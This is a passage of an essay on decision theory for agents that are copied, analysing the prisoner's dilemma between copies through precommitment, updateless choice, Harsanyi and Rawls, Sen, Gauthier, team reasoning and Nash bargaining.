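The agent does best by binding both copies to cooperate, even if it has no fondness for them and doesn't treat correlation between choices as a reason to act. Defecting will still dominate for each copy tomorrow, but tonight the agent is choosing a whole row of the table, which settles what both copies do. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that the top row is best.

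Before being copied, the agent wants the largest total, so like copies that care only about the total, it would prefer exactly one defector if T were 8. Even with the standard payoffs, it would sometimes accept one copy exploiting the other. Suppose it can bind only copy 1 and expects copy 2 to defect regardless. It should still bind copy 1 to cooperate, because that plan is worth 2.5 and mutual defection is worth only 1. Copy 1 then gets nothing, though it would have had 1 without any commitment. This argument therefore differs from the one about gains from trade, which requires each copy to end up better off.

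An agent can bind its copies in several ways. Armstrong mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment, rewriting one's own motives or decision procedure, and deciding to be a consistent person and making the effort. The agent has to do this before it is copied. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the chooser is born. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes, because nothing she commits to can affect the prediction. An agent that learns this morning that it was copied last night is in much the same position. It can now bind only itself, so under causal decision theory it should still defect.

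### From a plan for one game to a shared goal

A commitment about tomorrow's game doesn't cover later games. Commenting on Skalse's post about programs that share their code and compete for resources, cousin_it went further and argued that a very smart agent would have modified itself at startup, before seeing any observations. It would have adopted a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, with each copy's weight equal to the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

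If g(i, w) scores a world w from the standpoint of agent i, the new goal for two copies is

U(w) = q · g(1, w) + (1 − q) · g(2, w),

where q is the probability of being copy 1. Unlike the original goal, U gives both copies the same ranking of outcomes. When q is one half, their payoffs are those in the table of totals, divided by two, so they have no dilemma left to solve, in this game or any later one.

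Skalse replied that the reasoning applies beyond copies. Any agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate if enforcing cooperation uses fewer resources than conflict, and agreeing on a shared utility function might be an efficient way to enforce it. By the same argument, we should expect very intelligent agents to hardly ever have different utility functions. Cousin_it answered that agents with identical code reason identically before they observe anything, so the agreement "barely feels like trade at all". Trade between agents with different code is a much harder problem, which cousin_it said nobody could yet formalise.

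Cousin_it seems right that a common starting point makes a difference. Two strangers may both gain from a compromise, but neither has a prior probability of being the other, so they need another way to set the weights. Armstrong draws the same contrast by imagining a brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist who already exists alongside the others would refuse the brand, but their common ancestor would want them all to take it.

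Chris van Merwijk raised more practical objections. An agent may have to process observations before it can change its code, for example because it needs an external device. It may not know that it has copies. Many designs would also need major changes to their architecture before they could pursue a new goal. For example, he said that two human sociopaths couldn't adopt the average of their utility functions without significantly changing their brains. Cousin_it conceded that the claim was mostly about idealised agents, not humans. The need for a device is a serious problem, since an agent may learn which copy it is while looking for one, and may then no longer want the change.

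An agent may already have a copy before it sees any observations. If a program starts up in two places at once, two agents exist from the beginning, and neither knows its position. If one of them rewrites its goal, the other's goal stays the same. A causal decision theorist in that position would keep the selfish goal and hope that the other copy changed, because it would then get 5 instead of 3. Cousin_it's argument still works if each copy can count on the other to reason identically, but causal decision theorists reject that appeal to correlation. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, described making a similar mistake. He had forgotten to apply game theory, which was needed because more than one person was deciding, even though they were copies of one original.

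### Updateless choice and selfish agents

Some theories of choice would lead an agent to act as if it had made a commitment, even if it never made one. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes two versions of evidential decision theory. An updateful agent takes the act that is best by its current probabilities, which reflect everything it knows. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by some earlier set of probabilities, its prior. If the prior gives the agent an equal chance of being either copy, the best policy in the dilemma is for both copies to cooperate, and an updateless copy does so even after learning that it is copy 1.

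Armstrong, whose theory is a version of updateless choice, argues that selfish agents who don't know who they are will decide as if they cared about their copies. In his example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two agents in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each agent can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two possible agents are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and if the coin lands heads, each is equally likely to be the one created.

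| What Sleeping Beauty cares about | Worth after heads | Worth after tails | She buys if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all copies' gains | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| The average of all copies' gains | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself alone, identified by her body | −x if she exists, 0 if not | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, or whichever identical agent exists after heads | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

For the sum-minded Beauty, buying the coupon at price x is worth ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x. For the Beauty who cares only about her own body, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, or 0.5 − 0.75x, because she exists after heads only half the time. The second value is half the first at every price, so the two make the same decision. The remaining two, the Beauty who identifies with any psychologically identical agent and the one who averages, also decide alike because they get the same payoffs.

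A selfish agent can act like one who cares about her copies, but the kind of care she imitates depends on what she counts as herself. Armstrong takes the confusion over what counts as oneself as a sign that selfishness is "not a stable concept". He thinks agents that can change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to do so.

Armstrong's derivation also rests on an assumption that a critic may reject. His principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision excludes future copies with different preferences, so it doesn't cover selfish copies. To cover them, he adds another principle, that agents should decide alike in two situations if both allow the same combinations of linked decisions, with the same payoffs for each agent. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object that this builds in evidential decision theory. He answers that any agent would want to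 prescribe the principle to others, including its own future copies, and that one can think of it as a deal that benefits all selfish agents. This explains why they would welcome a general practice of following the principle, but not why one of them should follow it when the others' conduct is already settled.

### When the chances are unequal

The agent gave its two successors equal weight only because it thought it equally likely to be either. Let q again be its probability of being copy 1, and suppose it can give the copies different instructions. Mutual cooperation is worth 3q + 3(1 − q) = 3 for any q. A plan in which only copy 1 defects is worth 5q, and one in which only copy 2 defects is worth 5(1 − q).

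| Plan | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only copy 1 defects | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Only copy 2 defects | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above q = 0.6, the agent prefers that copy 1 defect while copy 2 cooperates. Below 0.4 it prefers the reverse, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it prefers that both cooperate. In general, the agent prefers that only copy 1 defect when q exceeds (R − S)/(T − S). That threshold is two thirds in Howard's tournament and 99.9% in Lewis's version of the dilemma.

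At q = 0.7, copy 2 gets nothing, which is worse than the 1 it would get if both defected, so tomorrow it would reject this plan. But the agent tonight hasn't made a mistake by its own standards, because it has weighted copy 2's payoff by its chance of being copy 2. The agent therefore gives the copies equal weight only if it has an equal chance of being each. If the agent can't give the copies different instructions, or they can't tell which of them is which, the problem disappears in this game because both must follow the same instruction and q has no effect.

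It is harder to say what q measures, because duplication differs from an ordinary lottery, in which one ticket wins and the others lose. After a duplication, both copies exist, and both remember wondering which one they would be. *The Anthropic Trilemma* supports equal weights with the example of an agent who will have two future selves, one seeing red and the other green. It seems that the agent should expect each colour with a probability of 50%. The essay also raises the question of whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors should get three times as much weight as someone who runs on one. If so, running copy 2 on three processors and copy 1 on one gives copy 1 a weight of only a quarter. The selfish agent would then instruct copy 1 to cooperate and copy 2 to defect, a plan worth 3.75, even though the copies' characters and payoffs are the same as before.

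A comment on *the iless eye* rejects the figure of 50%. Its writer expects to be the copy with a chance of 100% and the original with a chance of 100%, because both individuals will remember having expected it. This doesn't change the order of the plans in the dilemma, since giving both copies a weight of 1 doubles every value in the column for q = 0.5. But on this view, an agent that gives the copies unequal weights must care more about one of them, because the weights can't reflect unequal chances of being each one.

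Armstrong goes further in that direction. He thinks we should infer a useful notion of identity from an agent's preferences, instead of deducing its preferences from a theory of identity. This is a reasonable way to treat cases that ordinary intuitions about identity were never made for, but it weakens the argument from the moment before copying. If q expresses how much the agent already cares about each successor, then an agent that cares equally about both will plan for both equally, but the argument gives an agent that cares only about the original body no reason to change. That agent has q = 1 and most prefers that the duplicate cooperate while the original defects.

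### When a copy learns which one it is

Suppose the agent planned for both copies to cooperate, then wakes up and learns that it is copy 1. Its goal was "as much as possible for me", and "me" now means copy 1 alone. It would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting while copy 2 keeps to the plan. If last night's commitment physically prevents it from defecting, it can only regret missing the gain. If the commitment was just a resolution, its selfish goal now favours breaking it. An evidential decision theorist may still cooperate, since copy 2 has learned a similar fact and will probably respond similarly.

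In a comment on his essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai gives an example in which correlation cannot help. You are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist with equal chances values these options at 0.5 and 1, and so hopes that the chooser will be generous. Once the chooser knows its role, it prefers the 1 unit, if it is still an egoist. The other copy has no choice to make, so there is nothing for the chooser's generosity to be evidence of, and causal and evidential decision theory both favour taking the unit. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to change itself into some other kind of agent before being copied. (If its chance of being the chooser were above two thirds, it would have no such wish, because it would then agree with the chooser.)

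This is what people mean when they say that indexical values are not stable under reflection. An agent that has them and can rewrite itself would change them. Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent and finds that two are unstable in this way. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. In the second, the agent starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who didn't make the same observation. Copy 1 behaves like the second kind of agent when it reads its number and stops caring about copy 2. The third design is stable because its makers write a detailed description of one particular agent into its fixed utility function. Dai notes that humans aren't born with such a description in their brains. If someone duplicated an agent of this design, both copies would presumably work for whichever individual fitted the description.

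A commenter objected that an agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can simply point to itself. A pointer in a computer, which is a number giving the location of some data in storage, works in a similar way. It still works if someone moves the whole machine, but it refers to different data on another machine with different files. The comparison supports the commenter in ordinary life, where nobody is ever duplicated, but it supports Dai in the case of copies, because duplication puts the same pointer into two machines.

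The instability gives an agent a reason to change its values before it is copied, but it gives copy 1 much less reason to restore its earlier values afterwards. Dai observes that an agent whose concern narrows with each observation would do best, by its current standards, to freeze its current values, which for copy 1 means staying devoted to copy 1. A human might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and return to earlier values, and someone who returned to the values they held before the first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai says he doesn't know which is right.

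Meacham asks when a decision theory recommends itself, meaning that an agent using it would choose to keep using it. He sets aside agents who expect their utilities to change, such as someone who now values the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She would rather not leave her later decisions to that future self, but this is no fault in the decision theory. A copy's conflict with its earlier self can be read the same way. If learning "I am copy 1" changes what the agent wants, the two have different values, and better reasoning won't necessarily bring them to agree.

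### What an unbound copy owes to the plan

A copy that never made the commitment can agree that committing would have been wise and still ask why it should give up 2 units for a promise nobody made. Sometimes nobody could have made one. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that asking "What would I have precommitted to?" doesn't work when a machine creates the agents from nothing, as in Armstrong's coin toss, because no earlier self was there to commit.

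Armstrong answers that the history of a decision problem shouldn't matter. If two problems offer identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike, whether or not an original agent once existed. He imagines a Sleeping Beauty who has forgotten everything before Monday but still has her preferences and her knowledge of the problem. It seems that she shouldn't pay to recover those memories to make her choice. This is persuasive when the copies share a goal, since the memories wouldn't help her serve it. But a selfish copy could also accept that history doesn't matter, and conclude that an earlier self's wishes don't matter either.

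A defender of causal decision theory can also blame the copies' poor results on their inability to commit. Meacham examines a general principle, which he finds suggested in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, that bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He thinks we should reject it, and compares it with the proposal to let agents randomise so that causal decision theory can handle some awkward cases. An agent who can randomise has more options and so faces a different problem, and we still want to know what to do in the original one. The same is true of an agent who can commit. Even if an agent would have bound its copies to cooperate, it doesn't follow that an unbound copy should cooperate, or that we can excuse a theory under which unbound copies get 1 each.

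*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the theories related to updateless choice belong to a separate subject, "commitment theory", and don't compete with causal and evidential decision theory. On this reading, the calculation with half the sum is sound advice about what to commit to, and causal decision theory can be right about what to do if one hasn't committed. Supporters of updateless choice would not accept being limited to advice about commitments, because they hold that a copy should follow the best policy even if nothing compels it to.

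### Harsanyi, Rawls and the veil of ignorance

An agent that chooses for its successors without knowing which one it will be resembles the choosers in two theories of justice. In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that people make a moral judgement about a society when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational chooser in that position maximises average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described people who choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life.

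The agent in the first table reasons as Harsanyi's chooser does. (Harsanyi also has a separate theorem that derives a weighted sum of utilities without any veil.) But Harsanyi stipulates equal chances to model impartiality, while the selfish agent uses the chances it actually has, or believes it has, so the two diverge at q = 0.7. Anyone who insists that the agent use q = 0.5 anyway is adding a moral requirement of fairness between the copies that doesn't follow from self-interest.

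The agent has one advantage over Harsanyi's chooser, who must compare the satisfactions of people with different tastes. Two copies that have just separated share the scoring function g, so the agent can judge both futures by the standards it already uses for its own life. The advantage shrinks if the copies will come to want different kinds of things, as when one becomes a guard and the other an inmate.

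Rawls denied that people behind the veil have any basis for assigning probabilities to who they will be. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. In the dilemma, that means choosing the plan whose worse-off copy does best. Mutual cooperation gives that copy 3, mutual defection gives it 1, and a lone defection gives it 0, so both copies should cooperate whatever q is, even when T is 8, where Harsanyi's chooser would have one of them defect. Rawls meant his argument for the basic institutions of a society, not for small games, and a selfish agent that knows its chances has no obvious reason to ignore them. Still, his rule protects both copies, which the probability-weighted sum does not.

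Armstrong briefly mentions the veil of ignorance and doubts that it can cover every case of duplication. In his coin-toss case, a Beauty who identifies with her own body must consider a world in which she was never created, and he writes that it is unclear whether someone behind the veil can be ignorant of her own existence.

Rawls's critics raised the same problem of compliance that copies face. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so people aren't bound to something merely because they would have agreed to it. An agent about to be duplicated can avoid this objection by making a real commitment. Rawls required the people behind the veil to consider whether they could keep their agreement once they learned who they were. Two copies who find they agreed to 3 each will both be tempted to defect, but neither has lost anything by the agreement.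 Under the plan for q = 0.7, copy 2 would find it had agreed to get nothing so that copy 1 could have 5.

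## Is cooperating with a copy the same as sharing its ends?

At least three attitudes can lead a copy to cooperate. It may cooperate only because the other copy's choice will probably match its own. It may treat the other's payoff as its own because agents with that policy do better. Or it may care about the other copy and want it to do well, even if it gets nothing in return. In the ordinary game, where neither copy knows the other's choice, all three attitudes can lead to cooperation, so cooperating doesn't show which one a copy has.

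The attitudes lead to different choices if one copy learns what the other has done before making its own choice. Suppose copy 1 knows that copy 2 has cooperated. If copy 1 defects, it gets 5 and copy 2 gets 0. If it cooperates, each gets 3. Copy 1's choice is no longer evidence about copy 2's, so if correlation was its only reason to cooperate, it should now defect, under evidential as well as causal decision theory. If it cares enough about copy 2, it still cooperates, because defecting would give it only 2 more units and leave copy 2 with 3 fewer.

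Psychologists have run this test on people, though not on copies. Oesterheld quotes results from a version of the game that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky devised. Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they knew nothing about the other's move. If each participant chose consistently, at least 18% of them cooperated in ignorance but would have defected after learning the other's move, whichever it was.

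Concern for the other player can't explain those 18%, because if it makes cooperating better when the other's move is unknown, it must also make cooperating better against at least one of the two possible moves. Oesterheld points out that correlation does fit the pattern, since one's own choice is evidence of the other's only while the other's is unknown, but adds that the standard explanation is irrationality. Shafir and Tversky called it quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice influenced the other's without really believing that it does. Hammond (2008) takes up this idea in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*.

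### How much concern cooperation takes

Economists say people have social preferences if their utility depends on what happens to others as well as on their own payoffs. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives altruism as one possible reason why people cooperate in the dilemma. A common model of altruism, which Gold and Colman (2018) also use in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, gives a weight of λ to one's own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. Dividing by λ gives one's own payoff plus w times the other's, where w = (1 − λ)/λ.

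The weight w that copy 1 must give copy 2's payoff in order to cooperate depends on what copy 2 has done. If copy 2 has cooperated, copy 1 values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so it needs w above 2/3, which means giving copy 2 more than 40% of the total weight. If copy 2 has defected, copy 1 values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so any w above 1/4 is enough.

Between the two thresholds, a copy can care a good deal about its twin and still fail the test. A copy with w = 1/2 cooperates with a known defector, because 2.5 is more than 1.5, but defects against a known cooperator, because 5 is more than 4.5. The choices differ because a copy that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 unit and the other gains 4, while one that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 units and the other gains only 3.

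This middle range is particularly awkward for exact copies, because they can act differently only if they randomise. For two causal decision theorists with w = 1/2, in the only symmetric equilibrium, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and receives about 2.56 units on average, less than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

Concern can also make up for weak correlation. If p is the chance that the other copy matches one's choice, whichever choice that is, an evidential decision theorist should cooperate when

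2p(1 + w) > 5(1 − p)(1 − w).

With no concern, this gives the familiar threshold of about 71%. The threshold falls to 60% when w is 1/4 and to 45% when w is 1/2. So a copy may cooperate from a mixture of two motives, neither of which would be enough alone.

The concern needed for cooperation varies between games even more than the correlation needed. In general, a copy cooperates with a known cooperator if its concern w exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), and with a known defector if w exceeds (P − S)/(T − P).

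| Game | Cooperate with a known cooperator if w exceeds | Cooperate with a known defector if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Howard's tournament | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Collins's prisoners (years in jail) | 0.111 | 1 |
| Lewis's prisoners (dollars) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cares a thousandth as much about the other prisoner as about themselves is on the verge of cooperating, so cooperation there is weak evidence of shared ends.

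### Where updateless choice gets its weights

An updateless copy follows the policy that was best before it learned the other copy's choice, so it can also accept 3 when it could take 5, even if it does not care about copy 2. Suppose an agent knows that it will be copied, that one copy will choose first, and that the other will learn this choice before replying. If the agent is equally likely to end up in either position, cooperating in both is worth 3, while cooperating first but answering cooperation with defection is worth 2.5, the average of 0 and 5. An updateless copy that chooses second therefore still cooperates after learning that the first cooperated.

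Oesterheld gives similar advice to the participants who hear the postal worker's forecast. He thinks someone who had always reasoned correctly about such cases would cooperate even without a specific commitment.

In this game, the resemblance to concern is mathematically exact. An agent with a prior chance q of being the second chooser weights the two copies' payoffs by q and 1 − q, which is the formula for concern with λ = q. Equal chances give w = 1. A 60% chance of choosing second gives w = 2/3, the point at which the agent stops wanting the second chooser to return cooperation.

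The two attitudes differ in what can change w. If the agent had been certain all along that it would choose second, q would be 1 and w would be 0, and it would have planned to take the 5 (assuming that the first copy didn't choose by predicting the reply). That certainty would give someone who cares about copy 2 no reason to stop caring. An updateless copy can therefore pass the test without sharing the other's ends, and we would have to change its prior chances to find out whether it shares them.

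### Acting as if one had other preferences

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, the economist Amartya Sen (1974) argued that people can better satisfy their actual preferences by acting as if they had different ones. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Macintosh 1991) sets out the three preference orderings that Sen compared.

| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
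| Prisoner's dilemma | I defect alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
| Assurance game | Both cooperate | I defect alone | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | I cooperate alone | I defect alone | Both defect |

If two people act on the dilemma's ordering, both defect and each gets their third choice. Both cooperate if they act instead on the other-regarding ordering, or on the assurance ordering when each expects the other to cooperate. Each then gets their second choice by the dilemma's ordering, which is the one they really have. Sen concluded that people should bring each other up to have preferences that lead to cooperation, or at least to act as if they did. He also suggested that people could morally rank orderings as well as outcomes, so that someone could want to defect and still prefer not to act on that desire.

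With the standard payoffs, Sen's orderings don't correspond to moderate amounts of concern. A copy has the other-regarding ordering only if w is above 1, which means it gives the other's payoff more weight than its own. No value of w produces the assurance ordering, because w would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4. With Collins's jail terms, however, any w between 1/9 and 1 produces the assurance ordering.

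Macintosh objects that the argument is about pairs and doesn't show that either person should change alone. If I adopt the other-regarding ordering and you don't, you can exploit me, and if you do adopt it, I do better to keep my old ordering and exploit you. The assurance ordering is safer when choices are public, because then my cooperation gives you a reason to cooperate. When choices are secret, we may each wait for a sign that the other will cooperate, even if we both want mutual cooperation most.

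Copies can meet this objection more easily than strangers can, because any change an agent makes to itself before it is copied carries over to both copies. But if the copies already exist, copy 1 must again rely on correlation to expect copy 2 to adopt the same pretence. Hammond's analysis distinguishes these two ways of turning a dilemma into an assurance game. The first changes the payoffs, for example by supposing that people get a "warm glow" from cooperating. The second changes what players believe about others' choices given their own, and leaves all of an agent's ends as they were.

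Sen's argument also leaves the test unresolved. Copy 1 adopted the pretence to obtain mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. Once it knows that copy 2 has cooperated, keeping up the pretence leaves it 2 units worse off, by its real preferences, than defecting would.

### The constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to explain why an agent should keep its side of the arrangement without supposing that its ends change. His constrained maximiser still wants as much as possible for itself, but it is disposed to cooperate with anyone who has the same disposition. It defects against habitual defectors, and also against people who cooperate unconditionally, because it can do so without losing their cooperation. (Gauthier combined this with a rule for dividing the gains, which belongs to bargaining theory.)

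An agent benefits from the disposition only if others can tell who has it. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers and half always defect. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability a and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a defector for another constrained maximiser with probability b, and then gets 0 while the defector gets 5. With the standard payoffs, constrained maximisers do better on average if a is more than 2.5 times b. If they make up only a tenth of the population, a has to be more than 6.5 times b. Two agents who know that they are copies avoid much of this problem, since each can infer the other's disposition from its own.

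Even agents that recognize each other perfectly must still decide whether to keep their side of the arrangement. Macintosh divides the dilemma into stages. Both agents first reveal their dispositions, then one chooses, and then the other does. Revealing a cooperative disposition is worthwhile because it leads the other to cooperate. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But once the other has chosen, a defector's disposition does best. An agent that judges dispositions by their results should therefore change at that point, and an informed partner would foresee the change and not cooperate. An agent that has made its disposition irrevocable will cooperate, but Macintosh says that it is then forced to, which doesn't make the act rational.

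Gauthier later held that people should not carry out an intention if doing so would leave their lives worse than if they had never formed it. Cooperating in the test meets this standard, because the copy gets 3 and would probably have got 1 without the disposition to cooperate. The standard also excuses the copy that received nothing under a plan made before the copying from following that plan, since it would have done better with no plan. This seems a sensible limit on commitments, but a critic can still ask why copy 1 should compare 3 with 1 when it can now get either 3 or 5.

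Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Copies fit that model poorly, because each of them is reasoning about which disposition to adopt. If one copy treats the other's disposition as fixed, it ignores the likeness that made cooperation attractive.

Macintosh's own solution is for the agent to replace its preferences if cooperating is irrational given its current ones and new ones would lead to a better result by its present standards. In the ordering he proposes, the agent most wants to defect against known defectors and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. It ranks mutual cooperation second, and cooperating with agents whose preferences lead them to act in the same way third. It ranks defecting alone against such an agent lower still.

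With these preferences, copy 1 willingly cooperates after copy 2 has done so. But it hasn't adopted copy 2's ends. It wants to cooperate only with a certain kind of agent. If copy 2 became an unconditional cooperator, copy 1 would exploit it, even though copy 2 would need its help just as much. Someone who cared about copy 2's payoff would have no reason to treat it worse for being more generous. An agent can therefore change its preferences to secure mutual gain and still be indifferent to the other's good.

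### Asking what we should do

In theories of team reasoning, developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others, a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of the "What should I do?" of standard game theory (Gold and Sugden 2007, *Theories of Team Agency*). The member works out which combination of actions best serves the team's objective and then does its own part. In Gold and Sugden's basic version, everyone must know that all the members regard the team as a single agent, that they all want to maximise the same payoff function, and that one combination of actions maximises it.

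If the team's payoff in the dilemma is the sum of the two players' payoffs, mutual cooperation is best and each member should cooperate. A member who learns that the other has cooperated should still cooperate, because the team gets 6 if both cooperate and 5 if only one does.

This differs from concern with w = 1 in games where nobody's interests conflict. In the game that Bacharach named Hi-Lo, two players each choose high or low. They might get 3 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Copies that care only about the payoff of the worse-off copy face these same numbers in the dilemma. A player who expects the other to choose low should also choose low, so standard game theory can't rule out both choosing low. As Gold and Colman point out, giving weight to the other's payoff makes no difference, since both players always receive the same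 amount. A team reasoner compares the 3 each gets if both choose high with the 1 each gets if both choose low, and chooses high.

Copies that already share a goal may therefore still need team reasoning or correlation to coordinate. But team reasoning doesn't show why a copy with its own goal should join a team. According to Gold and Sugden, "I should defect" and "we should not both defect" are consistent because they presuppose different agents. I can't treat myself as a separate agent and as part of a larger one in the same piece of reasoning. Once there is a team, it has a good reason to prefer mutual cooperation, which yields 3 for each member, to mutual defection, which yields 1.

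Bacharach regarded identifying with a group as a psychological matter that depends on how a player frames the decision. Gold and Colman examine attempts to show that rationality requires such identification and find problems that are "probably insuperable". They think a moral argument is more promising. The obstacle for an argument from gain is that the gain depends on both copies changing how they think, and each copy can be sure only of changing itself. If copy 1 thinks as part of a team and copy 2 doesn't, copy 1 may get 0, because it prefers a team total of 5 to one of 2.

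### If the other copy is oneself

One could also argue that a copy's good is part of one's own good because the copy is oneself. Copy 1 would then count copy 2's loss of 3 units as its own, so defecting in the test would leave it worse off overall. It would also cooperate if copy 2 had defected, since the two together would get 5 instead of 2. On this view the test was never a prisoner's dilemma, because both columns of payoffs belong to one individual. The argument doesn't rely on correlation or on the gain from mutual cooperation.

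The view faces a problem that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both resulting people have his memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, we would probably say that he had survived. When both succeed, he can't be identical to both people, because they aren't identical to each other, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet it seems absurd that a double success should be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which one person can have with two successors, rather than identity.

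Parfit's conclusion gives an agent that is about to be copied a reason to care about both successors, but it gives the successors less reason to care about each other. Each is continuous with the original because it remembers the original's past and carries out its intentions. But neither remembers what the other has done since they separated, or carries out intentions the other has formed since then. They are very alike, but if likeness alone made someone part of oneself, a stranger with the same character would qualify too.

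Someone who regards a copy as part of themselves may not be mistaken, but that is a view about what to care about, and it needs its own argument. It would apply equally to a copy that could never return a favour, whereas the argument from mutual gain gives no reason to help such a copy.

### When the gain goes

Oesterheld recommends that correlated agents act on a compromise between their goals, but he denies that this makes them altruists. They adopt a new utility function in practice, but only because it serves the one they already have. He compares them with an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. His reasoning gives no reason to help people who would defect against their own copies, such as convinced causal decision theorists, but he cares about their welfare anyway, as he does about that of young children and animals.

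If the authorities left Spain alone, the egoist would stop going to Mass. But if she had found it too hard to keep up the act and had made herself a sincere believer, she would still have a reason to go. An agent that has really acquired an end, rather than merely acting on it, can keep that end after the gain stops.

Macintosh's agent chooses its new preferences as a means to what it wanted before. This is consistent with Bertrand Russell's view, quoted in Colman's *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (2003), that reason concerns the choice of means and has nothing to do with the choice of ends. By Macintosh's rule, an agent should keep its preferences if no others would serve them better. Once the agent has changed, it applies this rule to its new preferences, so losing the original gain is not in itself a reason to change back.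 Macintosh admits that it isn't clear whether wants are under rational control, or how someone benefits from getting what they used to want but no longer do.

An agent that changes its ends only for gain has no reason to change them more than the gain requires. In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, two copies get 3 each if the weight w that each gives the other's payoff, relative to its own, is just above 2/3. Raising w to 1 gets them nothing more. Macintosh's ordering, which still lets an agent exploit anyone who can't withhold cooperation, is the kind of limited change a self-interested agent would make.

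A longer future together can justify a larger change in the copies' ends. Suppose each copy often has the chance to give up c units so that the other gains b, where b and c vary and both copies get such chances equally often. A copy that gives the other's payoff weight w relative to its own will give whenever wb is more than c. If both have w = 1/2, neither will give up 2 units to provide 3, though both would gain over time if they did. If both have w = 2, each will give up 3 units to provide 2, and both lose over time. Each does best if both have w = 1. This is the strongest argument I can see from mutual gain to treating the other's payoff as equal to one's own, and it depends on both copies having equal chances to give.

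Now suppose that, from tomorrow, only copy 1 will have anything to give. If it gave only because it received gifts in return, it should stop. An updateless copy keeps giving if it once had an equal chance of being the one in need, and so does a copy that has come to care about the other for the other's own sake.

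## Which joint outcome should two copies aim at?

In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is the obvious target for two copies, because it is the only pair of choices that is better for both than mutual defection. If the copies can choose how much to help each other, many exchanges leave both better off. Some of these are better for copy 1 and others for copy 2, so a copy that is willing to cooperate still has to work out how much to give. Economists call this the bargaining problem.

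### The dilemma as a bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and tried to determine how much each should expect to gain. His model needs the set of feasible payoff pairs and the disagreement point, which is the pair the parties receive if they adopt no joint plan. In the dilemma, the copies can reach the four pairs in the payoff table. If they can also let a coin that both of them see decide between plans, they can reach any average of those four. The disagreement point is 1 each, because a copy with no plan to keep to defects. (Theorists disagree about how to choose this point in less symmetrical cases.)

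Even the standard dilemma then offers a range of bargains. If the copies use a lottery in which both cooperate with probability one third and otherwise only copy 1 defects, copy 1 expects 4.33 and copy 2 expects 1, the same as copy 2 would get without any plan. The reverse lottery favours copy 2 by as much. Many lotteries between these extremes benefit both copies.

Nash's solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

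| Plan | Copy 1 expects | Copy 2 expects | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| A coin decides which copy defects alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
| A coin decides between mutual cooperation and copy 1 defecting alone | 4 | 1.5 | 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A coin decides between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

No other lottery does better than the first row, so the Nash solution is 3 each. Nash did not simply assume that multiplying gains is fair. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

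- The parties never settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
- If the feasible set is symmetrical between them, they gain equally.
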